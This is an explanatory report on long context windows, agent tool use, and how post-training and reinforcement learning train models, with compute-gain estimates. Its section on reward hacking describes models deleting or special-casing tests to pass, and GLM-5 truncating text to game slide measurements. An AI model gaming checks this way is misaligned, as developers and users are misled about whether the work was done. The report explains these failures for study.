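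Lee suspected in November 2025 that models would fairly soon run into basic limits of attention. The 2026 scores are evidence against such a limit on finding passages, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon on programming tasks shows no sign of one either. But Lee was mainly concerned with work that takes people days or weeks, which requires far more than picking the right passage out of eight. Chroma tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its study is poor evidence about GPT-6 Astra. Its method is still the right way to check whether Astra's accuracy holds when the question's wording doesn't match the passage's and the distractors are subtle.

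### What a longer context makes possible

Models can learn a task from worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. A 4,000-token window holds about 20 examples of 200 tokens each, and a million-token window holds about 5,000, as many as a small fine-tuning set. Needle tests are a poor measure of this ability. For example, the simplified linear attention that Zhipu tried was worse than full attention on RULER but better at learning from many examples.

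A model can also learn from its own earlier attempts. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to discover by acting in them. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default scaffold, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9%, for $19,000, in a scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. The weights were the same, so the 37-point gain came from what the model could keep in its context. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from condensing older material, and it tests context management more than context length.

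With a long context window, programmers can give a model all of a program's code, if it fits, instead of guessing which files matter. A million tokens hold about 100,000 lines, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 10 tokens per line. In April 2025 Willison gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the entire code of one of his programs and a long discussion of a planned change, and asked it to implement the change. The prompt was 202,680 tokens long, and the whole exchange would have cost about 63 cents at the paid rate. Its response included the need to convert old database records, which Willison had not considered.

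Three months earlier, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, had written that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens of code. Willison's success is a single case with a newer model, so it doesn't really conflict with Gauthier's observation.

Agents also need long contexts because each tool call and its result go into the context, and an agent may need a test result from hours ago to avoid repeating a failed fix. How long a window lasts depends on what fills it. Epoch AI calculates that two screenshots per second, at 250 tokens each, would fill a million tokens in about half an hour and 10 million in about six hours. Text is much more compact, which may be why Mirendil describes 10 million tokens as enough for days of an agent's work.

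### Retrieval, summaries and notes

Developers still use the workarounds they had for short context windows before long ones existed, partly because long contexts are expensive. At OpenAI's rates, sending GPT-6 Astra 900,000 tokens and storing them for reuse costs $22.50, and each later call that reuses them costs $1.80. An agent that makes 100 such calls spends about $180 on reusing the stored tokens alone. If the scaffold cut the context to 20,000 tokens, the same 100 calls would cost about $2.

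Retrieval searches material outside the model and puts only the best-matching passages into the prompt. In Chroma's study, Hong and colleagues tested something close to the best case for retrieval. They asked each model 306 questions about past conversations, giving it either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did much better with only the relevant parts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of two events, although it did.

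However, the researchers had picked the 300 tokens using labels that marked the right passages. A real search has to find those passages, and it may miss them when the wording differs, just as a keyword search for Dresden would miss the sentence about the opera house. Retrieval also doesn't suit questions about the whole text, such as whether a contract lacks a usual clause, because no single passage contains the answer. Subquadratic similarly objects that the search discards material before it is clear whether the model needs it. The company sells long contexts, but its objection applies to any system that selects only once. An agent that can search again after reading the first results misses less, but it needs more calls and more time.

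Summarising, which developers call compaction, replaces old context with a shorter version when the window fills. OpenAI acknowledges that each round can drop details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. The losses add up because later rounds summarise earlier summaries. If, for illustration, each round kept 90% of the details that will matter later, about 59% would be left after five rounds.

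Notes in files avoid this repeated compression. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search the earlier windows for anything it did not write down. It mostly loses information that nothing prompts it to search for, such as a forgotten requirement that is still on disk. OpenAI introduced the feature as experimental and describes the losses from compaction without measuring them, so it is hard to say how much better notes are.

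These methods also make the distinction between a long context and a short one less clear, because an agent with a million-token window, good notes and a searchable history can work for days on far more material than the window holds.

### Long context as a form of learning after deployment

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so what it learns in one conversation is gone in the next. Epoch AI argues that very long contexts could partly fix this by letting a model keep months of its work in context and learn from it. It estimates that a person's reading and thinking amount to roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. A window of 10 million tokens would therefore cover about 100 days. With screen recordings included, eight months of work would take 10 billion tokens.

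Epoch AI suggests that models could use idle time to rewrite recent experience into a form that may be more useful than the raw history. It also suggests storing the experience as a trained KV cache instead of text, because a written summary may leave out much of how a person does a job. The company using the model would also have to record its work in digital form and share it.

The evidence for the idea is thin. Reasoning models can correct mistakes within a chain of thought, and Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 shows that keeping earlier reasoning can help a great deal, but neither is close to acquiring a skill over months. Epoch AI itself mentions models that ran a simulated vending-machine business and began losing large sums well before their windows were full, and users who start a new chat because the model keeps repeating its old mistakes. A long work history is full of abandoned plans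 and outdated versions, the kind of distractors that hurt accuracy in Chroma's tests. Epoch AI also expected windows to keep growing at some fraction of 30-fold a year, but the largest developers' windows have barely grown since.

The other half of the argument is that a longer window helps reinforcement learning by letting a model make longer attempts at a task, and so practise work that takes people weeks. It also helps with checking long answers and generating new practice tasks. On a research project that may succeed only once in many tries, developers would need many of these long attempts before the model had a success to learn from.

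Such training would be expensive and would slow research down. Epoch AI cites Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who considers this the strongest case for expecting slower progress. A team running experiments one after another can complete eight a day if each takes three hours, but only 52 a year if each takes a week. Running experiments in parallel helps only when the design of one does not depend on the result of another.

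## How post-training teaches models to use tools and act

A base model makes tool calls badly, if at all, because it has not practiced acting and responding to the results. Post-training gives it that practice. Developers first trained models to copy people, and increasingly they let models attempt tasks themselves and reward the attempts that work.

### One tool call from start to finish

Some training tasks described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* involve planning a trip. Before the model starts, the scaffold puts a list of tools into the context window, with each tool's name, required inputs and a short description. One entry is `get_all_hotels_by_city(city)`, described as "Get all hotels for given city". The instructions also specify the exact format for calling a tool.

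To find a hotel in Hangzhou, the model writes the tool's name and the city in that format. Special markers separate the call from the rest of the model's output. When the scaffold detects a complete call, it stops the model, looks up the hotels in a database and adds the list to the context as text. The model then continues, and might call another tool to find restaurants or write its answer.

This procedure has changed little since *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which a program paused the model whenever it wrote an arrow, which meant that a tool's result should come next. The model only writes text, so the scaffold determines what a call can do. The scaffold can refuse a call, limit how long a tool runs, or ignore a request in the wrong format.

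Many models also reason between tool calls. DeepSeek's earlier method deleted this reasoning when the next message arrived, so the model had to think through the whole problem again after every tool result. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the reasoning until the user sends a new message. Some scaffolds pass tool results to the model as user messages, which triggers the deletion, so DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off in them.

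### The loop that makes an agent

An agent repeats this cycle until it finishes or reaches a limit. In an invented example, a hotel booking program has 42 automated tests, and one fails. A user asks an agent to fix the fault, and the scaffold gives the agent tools to run the tests and to search, open and edit files.

| Step | The model's tool call | The result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | run the tests | 41 pass; in the other, `nights` gives −28 instead of 2 for a stay from 30 September to 2 October |
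| 2 | search the code for `nights` | the function is in the file `booking.py` |
| 3 | open `booking.py` | the function subtracts one day of the month from the other |
| 4 | change the line to subtract full dates | the scaffold confirms the edit |
| 5 | run the tests again | all 42 pass |

The model then describes the fix without calling a tool, and the scaffold ends the loop. The model got the function's name from the first result and the file's name from the second. The user never said which file to open. If the model's edit had been wrong, step 5 would have shown another failure and the model could have tried again.

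Most of the training for tool use teaches models when to search, which of several files to suspect, and when to give up on an approach. A prompt can explain the format of a tool call, but these decisions are harder to explain.

### Copying human demonstrations

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI taught GPT-3 models to answer questions by browsing the web through a text-only browser that the researchers built. At each step, the model received a summary that included the question and part of the current page, and had to reply with a command, such as one to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. The researchers write that a model with only pre-training could not have used the browser, because it would not have learned the format of the commands.

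People produced about 6,000 demonstrations by answering questions with a graphical version of the same browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to predict the command the person chose at each step. This supervised fine-tuning on actions is known as behaviour cloning.

A model trained only to copy people is unlikely to do much better than they do. Its training also mostly covers pages that competent people would reach, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

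To improve on the demonstrations, Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged which of two model-written answers was better. They used most of these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores corresponds to the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a difference of 1 corresponds to 73%.

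The largest model then answered each question 64 times, and the reward model picked the best answer. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same scores as rewards helped less. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 64. One possible reason is that the web is unpredictable, and a model with 64 tries can visit many more sites. However, choosing among 64 answers takes extra compute for every question, while reinforcement learning takes extra compute only during training.

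### Keeping the calls that improve prediction

Demonstrations are expensive, and the calls that people find useful may not be the ones that help a model. Schick and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, therefore had a model add tool calls to ordinary web text itself. They wrote only a handful of examples for each tool. The method has four steps:

1. The model marks places in a text where a call seems likely and writes several possible calls for each.
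2. A program executes all of the calls.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the next few tokens easier to predict.
4. The researchers insert the remaining calls and their results into the text and fine-tune the model on it.

The filter keeps a call if

L<sup>−</sup> − L<sup>+</sup> ≥ τ

L<sup>+</sup> is the model's loss on the following tokens when it is given both the call and its result. L<sup>−</sup> is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The second is included because the wording of a question can give away the answer, in which case the tool has added nothing. The threshold τ can differ between tools.

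The loss is a weighted sum of −log(p) over the next tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The weight is 1/3 for the first token, falls to 1/15 for the fifth and is zero after that, so a result has to improve the model's predictions within five tokens.

In one of the paper's example sentences, 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 2% without help and 90% after seeing a calculator's result of 0.29. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by ln(0.90/0.02)/3, or about 1.27. The filter would keep this call with a threshold of 1 but not with a threshold of 2.

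With a threshold of 1, the filter left 60,974 examples with a Wikipedia search but only 994 with a calculator. The researchers looked for calculations only in web texts with at least three numbers, but useful ones are presumably rare even in those.

The method suits tools that look something up or work something out. It can't teach a model to edit a file, because the edit would not help predict the next words of an existing web page. Schick and colleagues also allowed only one call per input in their tests, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly without answering, so Toolformer could not have carried out the five steps of the software example.

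### Fine-tuning on successful action sequences

Developers can also have a model attempt whole tasks, then fine-tune on the attempts that succeed. This works without demonstrations, but it requires a way to recognise success and a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

Successful attempts often contain mistakes. In the software example, the model might have made a wrong edit, seen a test fail and then made the right one. Training on the whole sequence would teach it to make the wrong edit too, but deleting that edit would remove the example of recovering from an error. *GLM-5* describes leaving the mistake in the text but excluding its tokens from the loss. The model then learns to correct the error without learning to make it.

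To begin reinforcement learning, DeepSeek needed examples that combined reasoning with tool calls, but it had examples of each separately, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. It therefore wrote prompts that asked for both, including one that allowed up to 20 runs of Python code during the reasoning. The model followed these prompts unreliably, but it produced enough good attempts for reinforcement learning to build on. DeepSeek also trained specialist models, including one for coding agents and one for search agents, and used their output to train the final model. That model performed slightly worse than the specialists until further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

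Some developers now add agent data before post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions such data in mid-training, a late stage of base-model training. GLM-5's mid-training included synthetic agent attempts and about 160 billion tokens of software problems paired with their fixes. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes agent training in both mid-training and post-training, using automatically generated data without human annotation. Because these base models have already had some agent training, comparing one with its post-trained version would understate what agent training contributed.

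### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning uses both successful and failed attempts, while fine-tuning on successes ignores the failures. Each task needs an environment, which consists of a starting state, a set of tools and a checker that tests whether an attempt succeeded. For the hotel program, the starting state is a copy of its files with the fault still in them, and the checker is the set of 42 tests.

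The model attempts the same task several times, each time in a separate copy of the environment. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. One might search for the right function, while another edits the wrong file and never corrects the mistake. After each attempt, the checker runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read the attempts or know the best way to fix the fault.

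The next step is to work out how good each attempt was for this particular task. DeepSeek and Zhipu both use group-relative methods, which compare an attempt with the others at the same task. In the original version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the advantage of attempt i is

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation

where R<sub>i</sub> is its reward. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failed attempt has one of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

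Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failed attempts less likely. It does this only for tokens the model wrote. It excludes the test program's output, which is also in the context, because the model should not learn to produce that output itself.

A limit prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much. In GLM-5's training on reasoning tasks, the limit was 1.28 times a token's old probability for increases and 0.8 times for decreases. If a token had a probability of 10%, the incentive to raise it after a successful attempt disappears at 12.8%, and the incentive to lower it after a failed attempt disappears at 8%. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

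*DeepSeek-V3.2* and the agent training in *GLM-5* subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the effect for groups of eight.

| Successful attempts | Advantage with division: success / failure | Advantage without division: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.88 / −0.13 |
| 2 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
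| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Division gives relatively more weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With or without it, a group in which every attempt gets the same reward teaches the model nothing. (When all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined, so the table follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero.)

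Tasks therefore have to be difficult but not impossible for the model in training. DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning on such tasks teaches the model to solve reliably what it used to solve only occasionally. Once it is reliable on easier tasks, it may start to solve harder ones that it used to fail every time, and those can then be used for training too.

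Rewards can be more detailed than 1 or 0. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a program checks the format of every tool call during training. A malformed call ends the attempt with a negative reward, which also saves the compute that the rest of the attempt would have used. Otherwise, the reward is 1 for completing the task, 0.1 for completing part of it and 0 for anything less. A language model judges success with the help of code, so the judgment is not quite as objective as a test result.

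### Why long tasks are hard to learn

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions to add a feature to a program, and the tests fail because of a bad decision in action 40. With one reward at the end, every action gets the same negative advantage, including many that were sensible. These errors average out over enough attempts, because good actions appear more often in successful attempts, but the number needed may be very large.

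Several methods give the model more specific feedback. One is the format check at every step. *ToolVerse* (2026) proposes another, which takes the separate turns of an attempt into account when calculating advantages. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues found a simpler method, which was to have the model write 15 more answers from the same collected passages after each browsing session. Answer quality affected the reward slightly more than browsing did, although browsing took far more steps. The extra practice at answering roughly halved the data needed for training.

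Success is also rarer on long tasks. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the other 92%. With groups of 32, about 28% contain one, but each group takes four times as much compute.

Long attempts also vary widely in length. Suppose seven of eight attempts take 10 minutes and the eighth takes two hours. If each runs on its own machine and training waits for the last one, the machines are busy only about 20% of the time. *GLM-5* describes a system that avoids this wait by generating attempts on some chips and updating the model on others. It can run more than 1,000 attempts at once, and it updates the model as soon as enough have finished.

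The drawback is that the weights may change several times during a long attempt, so part of the attempt comes from older versions of the model. Zhipu discards attempts that began with too old a version and ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. Discarding old attempts presumably removes long ones more often than short ones, even though the system is meant for long tasks.

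Environments can also crash during an attempt, which would penalise the model for a failure it did not cause. Zhipu removes the affected attempts from the group. If three of eight attempts crash, it repeats three of the remaining five to fill the group, and if at least half crash, it drops the whole group.

### Rewards that a model can get without doing the task

A checker only approximates what the developer wants, so the model may find a way to satisfy it without doing the task. This is called reward hacking or reward gaming. In the hotel example, the model could delete the failing test or make `nights` return 2 whenever the stay begins on 30 September. All the remaining tests would pass, but the function would still be wrong for most stays that run from one month into the next.

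Group-relative training strongly reinforces such a shortcut. If seven attempts try to repair the function and fail, and the eighth adds the special case, only the eighth gets a positive advantage, which is 2.65 in the version that divides by the standard deviation. The next group will probably contain more special cases. A shortcut that is easier to find than the real solution can therefore spread quickly, even if the model had no prior tendency to cheat.

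Zhipu observed reward gaming when it trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides. Part of the reward depended on measurements of the finished page, such as the width and height of its elements. Some attempts met the requirements by cutting off text that was too long or by manipulating the spacing. Zhipu changed the program that displays and measures the slides so that these tricks no longer worked. After training, the share of pages with exactly the right proportions rose from 40% to 92%. That figure alone can't rule out further gaming, because the reward measured something very similar. People also preferred GLM-5's slides to those of GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons, which is better evidence, although the two models differ in many other ways.

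Developers can try to close loopholes in advance, for example by keeping tests where the model can't change them or adding tests it never sees. This is harder for tasks such as writing, which have no exact check. *GLM-5* reports that reward models trained to score outcomes are fairly easy to exploit, while language models that write an evaluation are more robust but score less consistently. Zhipu combines both with fixed rules. In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from the cloned version. This limits how much the model can exploit errors in the reward model, but also how much it can improve.

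### How developers build thousands of environments

*EnvFactory* (2026) identifies two bottlenecks in this kind of training: too few environments with reliable checkers and too few realistic examples of tool use. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives unusually complete figures on how one developer dealt with the shortage.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real | synthetic |
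| Repairing and extending software | 24,667 | real | existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | existing material |
| General tasks, such as trip planning | 4,417 | synthetic | synthetic |

The software tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report problems there, and programmers submit fixes, often with new tests. DeepSeek collected millions of these reports, each paired with its fix, and filtered them heavily. An agent then installed the software and everything it needs to run.

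DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the programmer's own fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. This rule removes environments whose tests would not detect the fix, but the remaining tests may still miss faults the programmer did not think of. Zhipu used a similar method to build more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages for GLM-5.

To create the search tasks, DeepSeek had one agent pick an obscure person, place or thing, research it on the web, and write a question with an answer. Several other agents then tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept it only if a checking agent found that the original answer was correct and the other agents' answers were all wrong.

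Zhipu built its questions from a network of facts drawn from more than two million web pages. It used a different filter, removing any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight tries. Otherwise the model being trained could get the reward by remembering the answer, and would learn little about searching.

The general tasks are entirely synthetic. In one, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without visiting any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction twice. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total, with other rules for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a lot of searching, but a short program can check a finished plan.

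To build such tasks, an agent first fills a database with information from the web and writes tools for reading it. It then invents a simple task, along with a solution and a program to check it. The solution can use only the tools and ordinary logic, which guarantees that a model can solve the task without direct access to the database. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the checking program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder, adding tools if necessary. DeepSeek built 1,827 environments this way, some of which contain several tasks.

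On a sample of 50 of these tasks, DeepSeek's previous model solved 12% with one attempt and 26% with four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 40% with four attempts. So its successes were concentrated in the easier tasks, and many groups of attempts at the harder ones would have contained no successes.

Skills from the synthetic tasks carried over to other tools. DeepSeek trained one version of the model with reinforcement learning on only these general tasks, and it improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on only search and code tasks did not improve those scores. The search and code tasks far outnumber the general ones, so the results suggest that the variety of tools matters as well as the number of tasks. But the comparison is DeepSeek's own, and it does not show whether more search and code tasks would eventually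 have had the same effect.

A cheaper option is to have a language model simulate the environment by making up each tool's result. *ToolVerse* points out that such environments can be inconsistent and often fail to keep track of changes. A simulated railway might sell the last seat on a train twice, and a model trained on it could learn that seats never run out. ToolVerse therefore turns descriptions of tools into working programs.

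Generating tasks automatically can also introduce errors. For some of GLM-5's tasks, the same agent wrote the task, ran the automatic checks, and revised its work until it passed. Passing these checks confirms that the task runs, but not that the checker measures the right thing. For other tasks, a second agent looked for shortcuts that a model could exploit.

### Computer use

A model can call a tool like `get_all_hotels_by_city` only if somebody has written it. In computer use, the model instead operates ordinary software through the screen. The scaffold sends a screenshot, and the model, which must be able to process images, replies with a call such as a click 640 pixels from the left and 410 from the top. The scaffold clicks there and returns a new screenshot. Other calls type text, press keys or scroll. The loop and the training methods are the same as in the software example.

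Working from screenshots lets an agent use almost any program a person can use. *WebGPT*'s browser instead turned each page into text and gave every link an identifier. This approach works less well when the information is in the layout or in a picture.

But a click does much less than a call to a specialised tool. One call to the hotel tool returns every hotel in a city, whereas the same search on a website might take a dozen clicks and scrolls. The model can also miss a button by a few pixels or act on a page that has not finished loading. A task therefore takes more actions, and the model gets one reward at the end for all of them.

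Agents that can use a computer can also check models' work. In *GLM-5*, Zhipu used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test websites that models had built, because many faults appear only when someone clicks a button or resizes the window. The agent read the code, operated each site with clicks and keystrokes, and looked at screenshots before deciding whether the site met each requirement. On 130 requirements, it agreed with human experts 94% of the time, and most of the disagreements were about visual quality.

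Zhipu used this agent to evaluate finished models. Using it to provide rewards could extend reinforcement learning to work that ordinary tests can't check, but a model in training would have thousands of attempts to find cases that the agent judges wrongly.

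## How much post-training adds, and what it costs

Teaching a model to use tools took very little compute at first. WebGPT's developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 6,209 demonstrations of browsing, or between 10 and 25 million tokens, counting repeats. GPT-3 itself was trained on 300 billion tokens. Developers now spend much more compute on post-training, and researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or mostly brings out abilities they already had.

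### Gains and costs in 2023

The token counts for WebGPT come from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which estimates each technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and the compute it requires. The survey counts both the one-time compute for fine-tuning, as a share of pre-training compute, and any extra compute for each answer. It could often give only a lower bound for the CEG. If a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, the CEG is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

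| Technique | CEG | One-time cost | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; 1 on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT, more demonstrations | about 13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | above 9 on several tests | none | 10× |
| LATS scaffold | above 10 on short programs | none | 80× |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | above 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
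| InstructGPT | above 3,900 on following instructions; 1 on many language tests | 0.3% | 1× |
| Minerva, fine-tuning only | 5 to 1,700, depending on the test | 10% | 1× |

Most of the techniques in the survey have a CEG above 5, and the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pre-training compute. Toolformer, for example, trained on about 260 million tokens, which took roughly 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, compared with 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to pre-train the underlying model.

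WebGPT's figure of 13 comes from comparing models that had all learned to browse, so it does not measure the value of having a browser. Training on eight times as many demonstrations improved the models' answers more than increasing their size from 13 billion to 175 billion weights, which takes about 13 times the compute in pre-training. The extra demonstrations were a few thousand examples of people browsing, and their advantage may be limited to the kinds of questions they covered.

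LATS needs no training, but it uses a lot of compute for each answer. On programming problems it explores up to eight steps deep, tries five actions at each step, and calls the model twice per action, so an answer can take up to 8 · 5 · 2 = 80 times as much compute as a single call. A model with ten times the training compute would also use more compute per token, but only about three times as much if its developers increased model size and data in equal proportion. LATS is therefore more practical for solving a few hard problems than for serving millions of users.

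Compute figures also leave out human work. One technique in the survey used a checker trained on 800,000 human judgments about single steps of mathematical reasoning. Training the checker took about 0.001% of the pre-training compute, but the labelling would have taken more than 1,100 hours at five seconds per judgment.

### Which of these figures to trust

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and they name several that are probably too high. The estimate of 3,900 for InstructGPT is based on human ratings of its answers, and its developers trained it to improve those ratings. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting comes from a comparison with PaLM-540B, which was trained on too little text for its size, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they used data from newer models. The estimate of 20 for Toolformer comes from comparing models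 that also differ in design and training data, so the tools don't account for all of the difference.

The survey nevertheless treats the estimates as informative when taken together. Combining them partly cancels out random errors but does less to correct biases, such as the inventors' choice of favourable benchmarks. The typical gain may therefore be lower than the survey suggests, but fine-tuning that used 0.1% of the pre-training compute was probably still worthwhile.

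One also can't multiply the gains from different techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting and a trained checker both help with mathematics, but using them together would probably give much less than a 234-fold gain (9 × 26), because they would fix some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but had too few studies of combined techniques to measure them.

### The gain from reasoning models

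In 2023 the main techniques were prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on modest sets of examples. The next big step was to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. For early reasoning models, the estimate was on the order of 10 times as much on three tests of science and mathematics.

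Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who made the estimate, suggest that about half of the benefit comes from the training, because the trained model does better even with its reasoning turned off. The rest depends on a long chain of thought, which takes extra compute for every answer. A user who needs short answers that use little compute therefore gets only part of the gain.

The factor of 10 also doesn't account for the compute used in reinforcement learning. The net gain would be a factor of 9.6 if this training added 4% to the total compute, and 5 if it used as much compute as pre-training.

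The only widely used yearly rate for post-training as a whole is Anthropic's informal estimate of a 3-fold gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites it from Anthropic's safety policy, without a derivation. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and get a gain of about 20-fold, "with wide uncertainty". They point out that nearly all the techniques in the 2023 survey date from 2022 and 2023, which is too short a period to establish a trend. At 3-fold a year, the gain from reasoning models would equal about two years of progress, which makes the rate plausible but doesn't measure it.

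### The growing share of compute

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. The clearest figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. That percentage is about 12 times InstructGPT's and several hundred times WebGPT's. DeepSeek's later report on DeepSeek-V3.2 puts that model's post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

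Fine-tuning already took 10% of Minerva's compute in 2022, so a large share for post-training is not entirely new. But that fine-tuning was much like pre-training, since it used a large collection of scientific papers. Developers now use more compute to let models make their own attempts at tasks.

Leading American developers have disclosed how much their reinforcement learning compute has grown, but not how it compares with their pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A developer that started at 3.75% of pre-training compute and increased it tenfold on the same base model would reach 37.5%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to almost four times pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning compute can therefore grow much faster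 than total training compute for only a few years, and some of the recent progress may come from this one-time catch-up.

### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how much more reinforcement learning improves a model. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

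R<sub>C</sub> = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

R<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start and R<sub>C</sub> is the rate after C GPU-hours of training. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

As an invented example, suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, C<sub>mid</sub> is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points, and the second adds fewer than 4.

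In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Such forecasts let a developer stop an unpromising method early. They also help in comparing methods, since some that looked better with little compute ended up with a lower ceiling.

Some changes to the training method only helped the model approach the same ceiling sooner, so more compute could have replaced them, while others raised the ceiling. For example, when the researchers used more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. On the fitted curve, the old method would never reach 61% with any amount of reinforcement learning, so the gain in training compute would be undefined there, as it is for a model without a browser. But the extra precision made little difference to the same model once the other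 improvements were in place, so the ceiling depends on the whole combination of methods.

Two other changes raised the ceiling on performance. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but gave better results in the end, which is direct evidence that longer contexts can make reinforcement learning more effective. Starting from a larger model also helped: Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Post-training and pre-training therefore depend on each other, so dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

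These experiments cover problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and some in programming. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn training and interaction with an environment to future work. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, that how well such curves predict later performance varies with the training problems and the test. The S-shaped curve is a good guide for a developer with a fixed set of mathematics problems, but it's weak evidence about agents whose tasks get harder as they improve.

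### One attempt or 256

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that the model has learned to solve problems it could not solve before. It can also mean that the model now usually finds solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving each model many attempts at the same problem. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

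pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 50% | almost 100% |

Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%. The chance of solving it in one attempt (pass@1) rises by 49 points, but the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises by only about 8, because it was already about 92%. If the base model could never solve the problem, reaching the same 50% success rate would raise pass@256 from zero to almost 100%. A rise in pass@1 alone therefore suggests that training made existing solutions more likely, while a rise in both suggests that the model can solve more problems.

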